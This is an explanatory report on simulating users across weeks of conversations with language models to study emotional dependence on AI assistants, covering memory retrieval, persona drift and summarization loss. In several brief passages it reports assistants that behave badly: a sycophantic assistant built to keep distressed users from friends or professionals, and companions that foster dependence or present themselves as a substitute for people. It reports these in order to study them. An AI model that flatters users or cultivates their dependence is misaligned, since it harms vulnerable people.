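# Simulated users with memory across weeks of conversations, and whether they can predict dependence on AI

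## What a persistent simulated user is and why dependence takes weeks to study

A persistent simulated user is a language model that plays one person through many separate conversations with an AI assistant. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT ordinarily use one to write the assistant's side of a conversation. To make a simulated user, researchers instruct a model to write the human side instead and have it talk to a second model that acts as the assistant. They carry a record of each conversation into the next so that later conversations can build on earlier ones.

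Researchers build persistent simulated users to study effects that develop gradually over weeks of ordinary use, such as emotional dependence. A person is emotionally dependent on an assistant when they rely on it for emotional needs so much that they are distressed without it or it displaces other people in their life. Studying this in real people risks making some of them dependent.

### The basic loop

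Suppose a researcher wants to know how a particular assistant treats lonely people. She writes a persona, which is a description of a made-up user. Dana is 41, works night shifts in a hospital, moved to a new city after a divorce, writes in short sentences and does not confide easily. The researcher gives the persona to a model and tells it to write as Dana would. On Monday, the model starts a conversation with the assistant. Dana complains about her shifts and mentions that her sister has stopped returning her calls. The assistant responds sympathetically and suggests writing her a letter. After ten exchanges, Dana says goodnight.

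Each uninterrupted conversation is a session. When it ends, the program that runs the simulation writes a few lines to a file, noting that the sister is silent, that the assistant suggested a letter, and that Dana said she would think about it. The program also adjusts some numbers. For example, it might change loneliness from 0.70 to 0.65 and trust in the assistant from 0.30 to 0.40. Then it sets the date to Thursday and starts a new session. It gives the model the persona, the date, a description of Dana's mood and the stored lines that seem most relevant, and the model writes Dana's opening message. She might have sent the letter, or she might prefer to talk to the assistant about it again. After a few dozen rounds, the researcher has transcripts covering a simulated month.

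The file is the memory store, a record of past sessions kept outside the model. It soon grows long, so the program selects a few entries for the current moment, which is called retrieval. The numbers represent Dana's psychological state, meaning her current feelings and beliefs, which some systems store as text instead. Simulated time is the dates and gaps that the program declares, not the minutes it takes to run. Making a declared gap of three days affect Dana is a separate difficulty. The assistant under test is the AI system that talks with Dana, and it may have its own memory of her. A judge model, which is another language model, scores the transcripts against a written rubric. It might check whether the assistant encouraged Dana to ring a friend or offered itself as a replacement for one.

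Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, built a system with all these parts. Their simulated children and young adults talk to an AI companion on thirty simulated days. At the end of each day, a model condenses the conversation into a memory. Before the next day, it picks the three most relevant memories and shows them to both the simulated user and the companion. The psychological state is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, including one for separation anxiety, and each number can change by at most 0.2 a day. The judge model's scores never go back into the simulation, so they cannot affect later days.

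### What survives from Monday to Thursday

This machinery is necessary because a language model carries nothing over from one session to the next except what someone puts back into its context, the text it works from when it writes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) represents this as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing the model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, traces much popular confusion about chatbot memory to a failure to ask where the information is stored. Some is in the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and unchanged by ordinary use. Some is in the context, which has a limited length. The rest is in storage outside the model, from which software copies selected items into the prompt.

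Dana's Monday conversation leaves the weights untouched. The model that plays her on Thursday is the one that played her on Monday, and it could play someone else in between. Everything that makes it Dana on Thursday is in the prompt:

p = persona + date + psychological state + retrieved memories + Thursday's messages so far

An event can therefore affect her later behaviour only if some trace of it reaches that line. Suppose the most important thing on Monday was Dana's passing remark that she had told nobody else about her sister. If the stored summary keeps the letter and drops the remark, the Thursday model has no record that the assistant is her only confidant. This is summarization loss, in which detail disappears or changes when a program shortens past conversations for storage. Giving the model the full transcripts avoids this loss as long as they fit, but the model may still not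 use all the relevant details. Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) found this in *E2Sim*, a simulation of everyday life over many days, where models given the full history still failed to reflect relevant parts of it consistently.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. Suppose Monday's summary wrongly describes Dana as having no friends. On Thursday the model writes her messages as if this were true, the assistant responds with extra warmth, and the program stores a second session in which Dana has no friends. Her loneliness score rises. By the fourth week she may look badly dependent on the assistant because of an error in the first summary. A compounding artifact is a simulation error that enters memory or state and that later sessions reinforce. It is a particular problem here because it resembles dependence, which is also supposed to build on itself from one session to the next.

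### Why one conversation is not enough

Definitions of emotional dependence vary, and each study uses its own scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it in terms of intense emotional need and craving, unhealthy submission, and patterns of thought such as self-deception. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people how distressed they felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. Distress at separation is hard to detect in the transcript of a single session because the assistant is present throughout. It is just as hard to tell from one session whether the assistant is displacing other people. Dana's Monday message about her sister would read much the same whether she had already talked it over with three colleagues or with nobody.

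The spacing of a user's messages also affects what they may indicate. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions signs of mental distress ten times. Within one chat, this may be curiosity about the subject, but the same ten mentions spread over ten weekly sessions may point to something more dangerous, even though the amount of text is about equal.

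Some evidence from people suggests that the relevant changes need repeated conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that people who talked with a relationship-seeking chatbot over four weeks enjoyed it less as time went on but showed growing signs of attachment, which a first session could not have revealed. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people's responses to an unfamiliar study chatbot came to resemble their responses to their own AI companions only from the third week.

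The simulations do not all agree. Shen and colleagues found that companions scored poorly on emotional dependence, but this weakness appeared comparatively early in the thirty days. Short tests were more likely to miss problems such as misplaced trust in what the companion says. However, their judge model scores the companion's replies, so the result shows how soon a companion begins to handle dependence badly, which could well be the first day. It doesn't show how long a person takes to become dependent on the companion.

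### Why researchers simulate people at all

Mitchell and colleagues compare simulation with two ways of studying people directly. In one, the randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and question them at fixed intervals. Random assignment lets them conclude that the chatbot caused a difference. But participants have to turn up on schedule for weeks, and some drop out. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 11% of 2,028 people did not finish four weeks of weekday conversations. That loss seems modest, but it could still distort a study of attachment if the least attached people are the ones who leave. Participants also know that someone is recording them, and may talk differently as a result.

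Field studies look instead at conversations that people have for their own reasons, so the behaviour is natural. They also cover far more people and topics. But they cannot easily show cause and effect. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may be lonely because of the chatbot, or may use it because they are lonely. Companies hold most of the logs, which contain things that users never meant to show a researcher.

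Strong emotional attachment to AI is also hard to study because it is rare. OpenAI reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment, a figure cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A trial that recruited 2,000 of these weekly users at random would include about three people with such signs on average. A simulation can consist entirely of vulnerable simulated users, and it costs little to run. Gong and colleagues estimate that simulating seven days of work and home life for ten people cost about $7 and took 71 minutes, but that excludes the cost of running an assistant, because their simulation didn't test one.

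Ethics is probably the strongest reason to simulate users, but the argument has limits, because ethics committees do allow some exposure. Kirk and colleagues gave ordinary adults a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month, with approval, consent and continuous monitoring. But researchers could not have run the conversations in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) with human participants, so language models played both sides. In these conversations, users in distress talk to a sycophantic assistant (one that flatters and agrees) that has been instructed not to steer them towards friends or professionals. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), Min, Chandra and colleagues wanted conversations that run for months and include an acute crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, but such records are difficult to collect, and collecting them puts vulnerable people at risk. They add that most evaluations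 of AI support for mental health still cover a single turn or a single session.

The drawback of simulation is that it doesn't observe real people. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* warns that its transcripts are not evidence about real people, and that its simulated users' mild reaction to flattery does not show that a flattering assistant is safe. Mitchell and colleagues add that personas invite stereotypes, long runs drift into unrealistic scenarios, and most simulators cover only a few sessions. They also doubt that a model can reveal a risk that is absent from its training data. Dependence raises the opposite concern, because the training data surely contains many accounts of people who grow attached to machines. A simulated user may therefore act out a familiar story whether or not the assistant has done anything to encourage attachment.

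### The same person, and yet changed

Suppose that by the fourth week Dana, a simulated user who does not confide easily, is writing long, affectionate messages to the assistant every night. The assistant may have been there at three in the morning when nobody else was, and each confidence may have led to the next. If so, her experiences explain the change, which is what the researcher set out to study. But the model playing Dana may also have slipped back, message by message, into the fluent, agreeable manner that language models tend to have by default, which looks rather like affection. That would be persona drift, in which a simulated user's behaviour unintentionally moves away from its persona. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* that if a model playing a beginner starts to answer like an expert, the results of a usability test become meaningless.

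The final transcript alone may not distinguish the two, so researchers also have to check the earlier sessions for anything that explains the new behaviour. They can also run a comparison with a brisk, impersonal assistant. If Dana grows just as affectionate towards it, the assistant's warmth was not the cause.

An obvious remedy for drift is to hold the model to its description, for instance by showing it the persona again at intervals. This does little harm in a single conversation about one day. Over a simulated month, however, repeated reminders that Dana does not confide easily may stop her from confiding whatever the assistant does. Thirty days without dependence would then look like good news about the assistant, even though the reminders had prevented the change under study.

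Gong and colleagues call the two requirements continuity and development. Later behaviour should reflect what has gone before, and the simulated person's life should also progress. They count as errors both changes that the history doesn't support and adaptations that it should have led to but didn't. One of their tests shows that a measure of consistency can mislead. When they stopped their simulated people from forming new long-term goals, the consistency score rose from 53.6 to 58.5 out of 100, while the simulated people spent more and more of their time without any active project. This was a single run, but a plausible explanation is that someone who does very little has few chances to act out of character.

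Researchers commonly divide a simulated user into a part that stays fixed and a part that may change. Gong and colleagues fix background, personality, habits and long-term aspiration, and let goals, plans, knowledge and relationships change. In a study of dependence, this division is a substantive assumption. A researcher who makes distrust of machines a fixed part of Dana has largely decided that she will not become attached. Starting values also influence the result. Shen and colleagues give their most vulnerable users high initial scores on traits that can include a craving for attachment, so some of the trouble that follows must come from those scores. Keeping a persona persistent while allowing for the natural changes in a person's life is still a challenge, according to Mitchell and colleagues.

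Simulating eight weeks rather than one conversation allows more time for dependence to form, but also more time for the simulated user to drift, for details to be lost and for artifacts to compound. A longer simulated history may therefore better predict which people will come to depend on an assistant and which assistants will make them dependent, or it may mostly produce a more elaborate story. Finding out requires knowing how each simulator keeps its user coherent and where it fails, and then comparing its users with real people who have talked to a chatbot for weeks.

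## Generative Agents: memory, reflection and planning in a simulated town

The method used to simulate Dana goes back to *Generative Agents*, in which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a small video-game village called Smallville with 25 characters, had a language model play each one, and ran the village for two simulated days. The characters talk to one another rather than to an AI assistant, and the study was not about dependence. But the program faced the same problem as any persistent simulated user, which is how to make a model that carries nothing over behave like someone with a past. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) write in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* that most retrieval-based memory systems still use the Smallville program's method of choosing memories, and that almost everything since refines or replaces one part of that method.

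### The memory stream

Each character begins as a paragraph about their job, temperament and relationships. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program splits the paragraph into phrases and stores each one as a memory in a list that Park and colleagues call the memory stream. It then keeps adding to the list. Most entries are observations of what the character does or notices, such as setting out the pastries or finding the refrigerator empty. Each entry holds a sentence of text and the times the program created it and last retrieved it. New entries never replace old ones, so if Dana's sister wrote back after a month, a stream like this would still include the earlier entries about her not replying, along with a new one about her letter.

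Park and colleagues used an early version of ChatGPT, which could not take in a whole memory stream at once. They found that summarizing everything worked badly. When they asked Isabella, who runs the café, what she was passionate about, a summary of her memories produced a bland answer about events and cleanliness, while a few well-chosen memories produced a better one about making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party. Some models can now take in a million tokens (word fragments) or more, but Sheverev and colleagues point out that rereading the entire history at every turn is slow and expensive, and that details in the middle of a long text are most likely to get lost.

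### The retrieval score

To choose memories for a given moment, the program gives every entry three numbers.

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory. If the program doesn't retrieve the memory again, recency falls from 1 to about 0.89 after a day, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after four weeks.

The language model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the program stores it. Cleaning a room gets a 2 and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8. The prompt lists a break-up and a college acceptance as examples of a 10, so the scale measures how much an event matters, not whether it was good or bad. Rating memories this early could be a problem in a study of dependence. Dana's first chat at three in the morning might get a 3, even if it later turns out to have started the dependence.

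Relevance measures how closely a memory's meaning matches the current situation. The program converts the memory and a description of the situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and computes the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine closer to 1 indicates a better match.

Because the three numbers have different ranges, the program rescales each so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

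scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Then it adds them up:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

The α's are weights, and Park and colleagues set all three to 1. The prompt includes as many of the highest-scoring memories as fit.

### A worked example

Suppose Dana starts a conversation four weeks after her first session and says it is her sister's birthday. Her memory store holds only four entries, to keep the arithmetic short. The hours, ratings and cosines are invented, and the arrows show the rescaling.

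| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana has told nobody else about her sister | 672 | 0.034 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.70 → 1 | 2.00 |
| The assistant comforted Dana on a lonely Sunday | 168 | 0.431 → 0.41 | 5 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.70 | 1.68 |
| Dana's shifts have changed | 24 | 0.887 → 0.89 | 4 → 0.43 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Dana bought milk | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |

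The oldest memory has almost no recency left but still ranks first, with twice the score of the memory about milk. The design is meant to let an agent recall an important event after a month if something prompts it.

Now suppose there is room in the prompt for two memories. The program retrieves the first two, which resets their hours to zero. Three days later Dana starts a new session by complaining about her shifts. The new cosines are 0.75 for the changed shifts, 0.35 for the lonely Sunday, 0.30 for the sister and 0.20 for the milk. Leaving aside anything that the birthday conversation added to the store, the scores are:

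| Memory | Score if retrieval refreshes recency | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Dana has told nobody else about her sister | 2.18 | 1.18 |
| The assistant comforted Dana on a lonely Sunday | 1.84 | 1.26 |
| Dana's shifts have changed | 1.43 | 2.32 |
| Dana bought milk | 0.96 | 1.00 |

When Dana complains about work, the retrieval rule that Park and colleagues used gives the model her memories of her sister and her lonely Sunday. The model will probably bring them up. The program then stores another memory about loneliness and marks the two old ones as recent again, so loneliness can crowd out the rest of Dana's life. A researcher could easily mistake this compounding artifact for brooding. People also find it easier to recall what they have recalled recently, but the rule's decay factor of 0.995 is an engineering setting rather than a measurement of how anyone forgets.

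The rescaling also removes the effect of a long silence on what is remembered. If a week passes and the program neither stores nor retrieves anything, every recency value shrinks by the same factor, 0.43, and the rescaling cancels the change. Given the same opening message, Dana would remember the same things after three weeks of silence as after three days. This hardly matters in Smallville, where the characters notice something new all the time, but it matters more for a simulated user who exists only during sessions.

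### Reflection and planning

Characters with only observations to draw on made rather shallow choices. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a student, whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he named the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often, although the two barely spoke. Reflection lets the characters draw general conclusions from many small events. The program adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection whenever the sum passes 150, which happened two or three times a day. It gives the model the latest 100 memories and prompts it for three general questions it could answer from them. It then searches the memory stream with each question, gives the model the results, and prompts it for five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that support it. The insights go back into the stream as new memories. With them, Klaus chose Maria, who shares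 his interest in research.

Later reflections can build on earlier ones, which is both useful and risky for a study of dependence. The model might conclude from four separate nights that Dana can only really talk to the assistant, and that thought can come back in conversations about anything. If it rests on a misreading, so will any conclusions the model draws from it. A researcher can use the stored numbers to trace a conclusion back to the events behind it, which is one way to tell an explained change from persona drift.

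The reflection threshold of 150 also suits a simulated town better than a chat. If each of Dana's sessions leaves four memories with an average importance of 5, her first reflection comes after the eighth session. Reflections may also be retrieved infrequently. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) assessed memory designs including the one from *Generative Agents*, and its retrieval logs contained mostly word-for-word observations and fewer reflections.

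Planning keeps a character's behaviour coherent over time. A model that decides from moment to moment what Klaus should do next sends him to lunch at 12:00, at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because each lunch is plausible by itself. The model therefore drafts each day in advance, using a description of the character and a summary of the previous day. It writes an agenda of five to eight items, then divides it into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The program stores these plans in the memory stream with everything else. After each new observation, the model decides whether the character should carry on or react, and if the character reacts, the model rewrites the rest of the plan. A simulated user who only chats has less need of a timetable, but any long simulation can produce behaviour that is believable at every step and still makes no sense as a whole.

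### What the raters judged

At the end of the two days, Park and colleagues asked the characters 25 questions covering self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises ("Your breakfast is burning!") and reflection. They collected answers from the full program and from three versions with parts switched off, and paid crowdworkers to study a character's life and answer in that character's voice. Then 100 other people each watched a replay of one character's life, with access to the character's memories, and ranked the five sets of answers by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a rating system from online gaming. Two versions with equal scores would each win about half of their comparisons.

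| Source of the answers | Believability score |
|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker playing the character | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. Park and colleagues put the gap between the top and bottom scores at eight standard deviations. That figure is a poor guide to how much more believable the answers were, because the standard deviation here measures uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more people vote.

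Every version answered from the same two simulated days, which the full program had generated. The comparison therefore shows what each kind of memory contributes to interview answers, but not how a character would have developed after living without reflections or plans. Park and colleagues expect the differences would have been larger in that case, which seems likely, but they did not test this.

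Generative Agents also reports results for the town as a whole. At the start, only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party, and after two days 13 of the 25 characters did. News of Sam's campaign for mayor spread from one character to eight. Of the 12 characters who heard about Isabella's party, five came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

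The failures are more useful for anyone building a simulated user. Sometimes agents failed to retrieve the right memories. Rajiv told the interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election at Isabella's party but was unsure whether there was a party. At other times agents added details to what they knew. Isabella correctly reported that Sam was running but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, evidently because the model's training data included the economist of the same name. Even small additions like these could start a compounding artifact.

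The characters were also too polite. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him it had been good to talk, as always. Other characters suggested events for Isabella's party that had nothing to do with her interests, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely turned one down. She later told the interviewer that she was very interested in literature, an interest that had taken less than two days to appear. Park and colleagues suspect the cause is instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests helpfully. A simulated user with the same tendency would probably warm to almost any friendly assistant.

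### Why believability over two days is not accuracy over weeks

The raters compared each answer with the character's recorded life and with their own sense of how people behave. Isabella was fictional, so they could not compare her answers with a real person's. Believability is a reasonable test for a video game, one of the uses Park and colleagues had in mind, but a weak test for prediction, because incompatible stories can be equally believable. If Dana came to need the assistant every night in one run and lost interest after ten days in another, a rater might accept both. Only observing people like Dana could show which outcome is more common, or what makes the difference.

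The crowdworkers' low score supports the same conclusion. Raters found a language model more believable than crowdworkers who had studied the same character. The crowdworkers were not actors, and Park and colleagues did not present them as the best that people can do. Still, if a real person's answers can be rated less believable than a model's, a high score does not show that a real person would behave as the simulation does.

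Two days was also too short to test the design much. A memory from the first morning still had about 79% of its recency score at the end, even if the program had never retrieved it. The characters had gone through four to six rounds of reflection, whereas four weeks at the same rate would bring 56 to 84, and each round could build on earlier mistakes. As their memories accumulated, some characters learned about more places and had already begun to eat lunch at the bar, which was meant for the evening. Park and colleagues call for longer tests and warn that a carefully worded conversation could convince a character of a past event that never happened. An assistant that keeps referring to a close friendship might unintentionally do this to a simulated user.

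Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy directly in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*. They recorded 43 hours of a working week in a shared office with 11 cameras, then simulated the five people who were there most, using characters adapted partly from the Smallville design. They tried six ways of informing the model about each person. The kind of written persona made fairly little difference. Adding statistics on what people do at each time of day, and on what they tend to do next, brought the simulation closer to the overall pattern of activity, but the simulated days then had too many short episodes and each person's days were too alike. A good match for the group could therefore hide errors about individuals, which is a problem for predicting which users will become dependent. The study also covered days rather than weeks, and it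 tested when people use a computer, talk or eat, which is surely easier to simulate than attachment. Other researchers have built agents from interviews with real people, so they can check the agents' answers against those people's own.

### How later simulators changed the design

Many changes concern the score. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, keeps recency and importance but matches memories by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time. Mesa-LLM, a programming library for simulations, keeps the 0.995 and the rescaling, but its *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* calculates recency from a memory's age, so retrieving a memory no longer makes it count as recent. That removes one cause of the crowding in Dana's example. However, the code does not yet include relevance, and by default it keeps only the latest 200 entries, so even the most important event eventually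 drops out. It also counts steps of the simulation instead of hours, so copying the 0.995 without checking the unit can greatly change what a simulated person remembers. If a step is a day, a four-week-old memory keeps 0.87 of its recency rather than 0.03.

Simulators meant to run for weeks tend to store some information outside the memory stream. In the simulation by Shen and colleagues, daily summaries record only what the user and companion said and did, while interpretations, such as guesses about motives, go into the psychological state. Gong and colleagues store goals, plans and known facts separately, so that keeping track of an unfinished project does not depend on retrieval happening to find it. This addresses a weakness that *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) identifies in retrieval by similarity, which ignores causal relations and lasting commitments.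 For example, if Dana has promised to ring her sister on Sunday but writes about her shifts that day, nothing in the wording of her message would lead the system to retrieve the promise.

Most current work on memory aims to help assistants remember whatever is useful for a task. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid growth, with hundreds of papers in 2025 alone, and a shift from hand-written rules towards training models by trial and reward to manage what stays in their context. Sheverev and colleagues describe a system that rewards the model for answering questions correctly. That reward makes sense for an assistant, but a simulated Dana should sometimes forget what her sister wrote and remember how it made her feel, and rewarding correct answers would train the model not to do this.

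## LIFELONG-SOTOPIA: what full and summarized memories do over many episodes

The characters in Smallville lived for only two days. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) took pairs of characters through 40 conversations and compared showing the model every earlier conversation in full with showing it a short summary of each. The study measures how well a model stays in character as its history grows. It does not measure attachment, and neither character is an AI assistant. But anyone building a simulated user has to make the same choice between a full transcript, which can distract the model, and a summary, which leaves things out.

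### Forty episodes

Goel and Zhu took their characters from SOTOPIA, an earlier platform for testing the social skills of language models. Each character has a name, an age, a job, a personality and a relationship with the other character, such as friend or stranger. Each conversation, or episode, has its own scenario, and both characters have private goals. In one scenario, a character tries to persuade the other to give to charity. Later episodes repeat the request for other charities, and a character who has already given may be less willing to give again. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 played the characters.

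GPT-4 scored each character from 0 to 10 on goal completion and on believability, meaning how natural the behaviour was and how well it fitted the character. Goel and Zhu noticed that GPT-4 scored believability too high, mostly in later episodes, so they turned the failures they had seen into eight checks. To test GPT-4's judgments, a human annotator rated 100 episodes for each check, half of which GPT-4 had passed.

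| What the character should do | Episodes out of 100 on which GPT-4 and the annotator agreed |
|---|---|
| Avoid repeating sentences | 90 |
| Keep its own traits and not imitate the other character | 87 |
| Respond to what the other character said | 86 |
| Pursue its own goal for the episode | 85 |
| Avoid stalling | 84 |
| Avoid reciting its private goal | 81 |
| Open in a way that fits the current scenario | 80 |
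| Leave soon after settling its goal | 78 |

Each failed check costs five points:

believability = max(first score − 5 × failed checks, 0)

Two failures therefore reduce even a perfect score to zero. This makes the measure sensitive but also exaggerates small faults. Repeating a sentence lowers the score as much as taking on the other character's personality, which would do far more damage to a study of dependence.

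### Why full transcripts distracted the models

With full transcripts as memory, both scores fell for all three models as the episodes accumulated. GPT-4o's believability fell most steeply, and much of the drop came in the first few episodes. Characters confused themselves with their partners, pursued goals from old scenarios and opened conversations by referring to the wrong occasion.

The confusion of identities is especially worrying for a simulated user. Half of Dana's full history would be the assistant's words. If the model playing her picked up the assistant's warm, attentive style, she would seem to be growing fond of the assistant.

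Newer models are much better at finding facts in a long history. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, planted facts in the first eight of 50 sessions and asked about them at the end. Given the full transcript, gpt-4o-mini answered 8% of the questions correctly, gpt-6-luna 94% and claude-haiku-5.5 97%. However, in a longer history where a fact about the user had changed 30 times, gpt-6-luna could usually give the latest version (83%) but rarely the number of versions (6%). A model playing Dana might find her resolution to stop chatting after midnight without recognizing that she has made it many times before.

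A long history can also interfere with reasoning. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models answered questions that stayed easy throughout. After turn 20, their accuracy was 0.10 to 0.14 with the dialogue history, but 0.82 to 0.86 with a verified summary of the current state. Playing a character differs from both of these tasks, so only a repeat of LIFELONG-SOTOPIA with current models would show how much of the original decline remains.

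### What summaries fixed

In the second condition, the model writes a summary of 200 to 300 words after each episode. The summary covers what happened, any useful negotiating techniques, and what the character learned about the other character. In each new episode, the program shows the model all the earlier summaries, which total fewer than 12,000 words even at the end. With this memory, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept nearly perfect scores throughout, and Llama 3.1's scores declined much less than in the first condition.

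We can learn little from that result about how well the models remembered, because Goel and Zhu generated the scenarios independently and shuffled them. A character could usually do well by treating each episode as new. In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in tests of assistants with memory. Assistants completed 99.9% of their tasks with or without memory.

Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five harder scenarios that depend on earlier ones. In one, a character who got tired of driving on a previous trip wants a friend to agree in advance to take turns. GPT-4o averaged 5.9 out of 10 for goal completion without memory and 6.9 with summaries of 40 episodes. The other models scored between 6.6 and 6.8 with summaries. People who played one of the two characters kept their high scores. One of them, trying to win back a neglectful friend, suggested an aerial silks show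 because the friend had earlier mentioned loving such shows.

The models were almost as believable in the harder scenarios, so the gap came from poor use of the past rather than from breaking character. A simulated user with the same weakness could sound like Dana in every session while her history had little effect on what she did.

Goel and Zhu also varied the length of GPT-4o's summaries. Summaries of 300 words worked better than those of 50 or 1,000, and the 1,000-word ones did worst. Leaving out any of the three topics also lowered the scores. The best length probably depends on the model, but the summary instructions matter for any model. The instructions here asked about negotiation but never about how the character felt.

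### One summary or thirty rewrites

In LIFELONG-SOTOPIA the model summarizes each episode once and never changes the summary, much as Shen and colleagues' program stores a separate memory for each simulated day. Other programs keep one running summary, which the model rewrites after every session using the old summary and the new conversation. This keeps the text short, but anything Dana said in the first session is lost if a later rewrite leaves it out.

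Suppose each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability p. If the rewrites are independent, the detail survives n of them with probability pⁿ:

| Chance of surviving one rewrite | 10 rewrites | 30 rewrites | 60 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

These probabilities are realistic. Zhu and colleagues tested a running summary with a word limit of about 2% of the history. By session 50, gpt-4o-mini had lost 88% of the early facts and gpt-6-luna had lost 56%. If those losses were spread evenly over the 42 rewrites after session 8, each rewrite would keep about 95% of the remaining facts for gpt-4o-mini and 98% for gpt-6-luna, although the losses include facts that never reached the summary. Newer models did not always do better. The older claude-haiku-4.5 lost only 22%, while claude-haiku-5.5 lost 60%.

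The formula is not quite right to assume that every detail faces the same risk at every rewrite, or that a detail's survival in one rewrite is unrelated to its survival in the next. Zhu and colleagues followed one fact, a user's favourite skincare brand, through gpt-6-luna's running summary. It stayed intact for 30 sessions but gradually moved towards the end of the text. When the summary then exceeded its word limit, the program cut off the end, including the brand.

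Details also differ in how prominent they are. Suppose the more prominent half of Dana's details never disappear, and each of the others survives each rewrite with probability 0.90. The first rewrite still keeps 95% of all details on average. After 30 rewrites, 52% of all details remain, compared with 21% before, but only 4% of the less prominent half remain.

Writing notes once and retrieving them later avoids the repeated losses, but the program then has to find the right note. Zhu and colleagues stored every exchange word for word, so nothing was lost, but gpt-6-luna's accuracy still fell from 99% to 62% between sessions 8 and 50 as similar entries accumulated. The wrong answers were usually facts about someone else, stated confidently. When the researchers asked which bank a user's budgeting app worked with, six of seven memory systems gave the bank linked to another person's app.

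Accuracy fell further when a request depended on a remembered fact without naming it, as in a request to email "my nutritionist". A simulated user like Dana nearly always has to recall facts this way, because an assistant seldom asks her directly for the fact that should shape her reply.

How the program words its notes also affects retrieval. Ma and colleagues gave each of 50 simulated users 31 hidden details and tried to reconstruct them from an assistant's memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, raw transcripts scored 0.62 when the reader saw everything and 0.50 when it saw only the five retrieved items. Linked notes written by a model scored 0.61 and 0.54. This suggests that raw transcripts preserve slightly more detail, but notes may be easier to search.

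A notebook that the model edits after each session is a compromise. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, gpt-6-luna lost only 9% of the facts this way and gave outdated answers for 6% of those that had changed. But the method needs a capable model. In one run, gpt-4o-mini deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. Even strong models may do badly when the notebook holds lessons rather than facts. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) followed agents that managed their own memory of past tasks. The memories helped at first, but by step 400 the agents did no better than without memory, and in some cases worse.

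### The details that matter for dependence

Most of these tests cover names, numbers and preferences, but a study of dependence needs other information. If Dana hesitates before confiding and later stops hesitating, her trust has changed. If she resolves to log off at midnight and is still writing at two, she may be losing control over her use. If she mentions a colleague called Priya in the first week and never again, the assistant may have displaced a friend, but noticing this requires remembering the first mention.

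Summaries tend to drop such details because people mention them briefly and often only once. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "summarization drift" to describe how repeated compression removes rare details and leaves a generic history. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured a similar loss in a conversation about a software project, which contained 20 unusual requirements, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. Several rounds of summarizing removed 54% of them, and the model used ordinary defaults instead. By analogy, Dana would gradually become a typical lonely person, who is usually portrayed as growing attached to the AI.

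Long conversations add to the problem. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found that as sessions became longer and denser, models wrote smaller and less informative memories of them. So the three-hour conversation in which Dana first talks about her divorce could leave a poorer record than a short chat about shifts.

Some details also lose their meaning when a summary separates them. A broken resolution, for example, consists of a promise and a later failure to keep it. If each has a 0.21 chance of surviving and the losses are independent, the chance that both survive is only about 0.05. Ma and colleagues found that one-off events were much harder to reconstruct than preferences about how the assistant should help. With five retrieved items, events scored 0.23 to 0.35 and preferences 0.72 to 0.74. They suggest that memory systems often keep an event but lose its connection to what followed.

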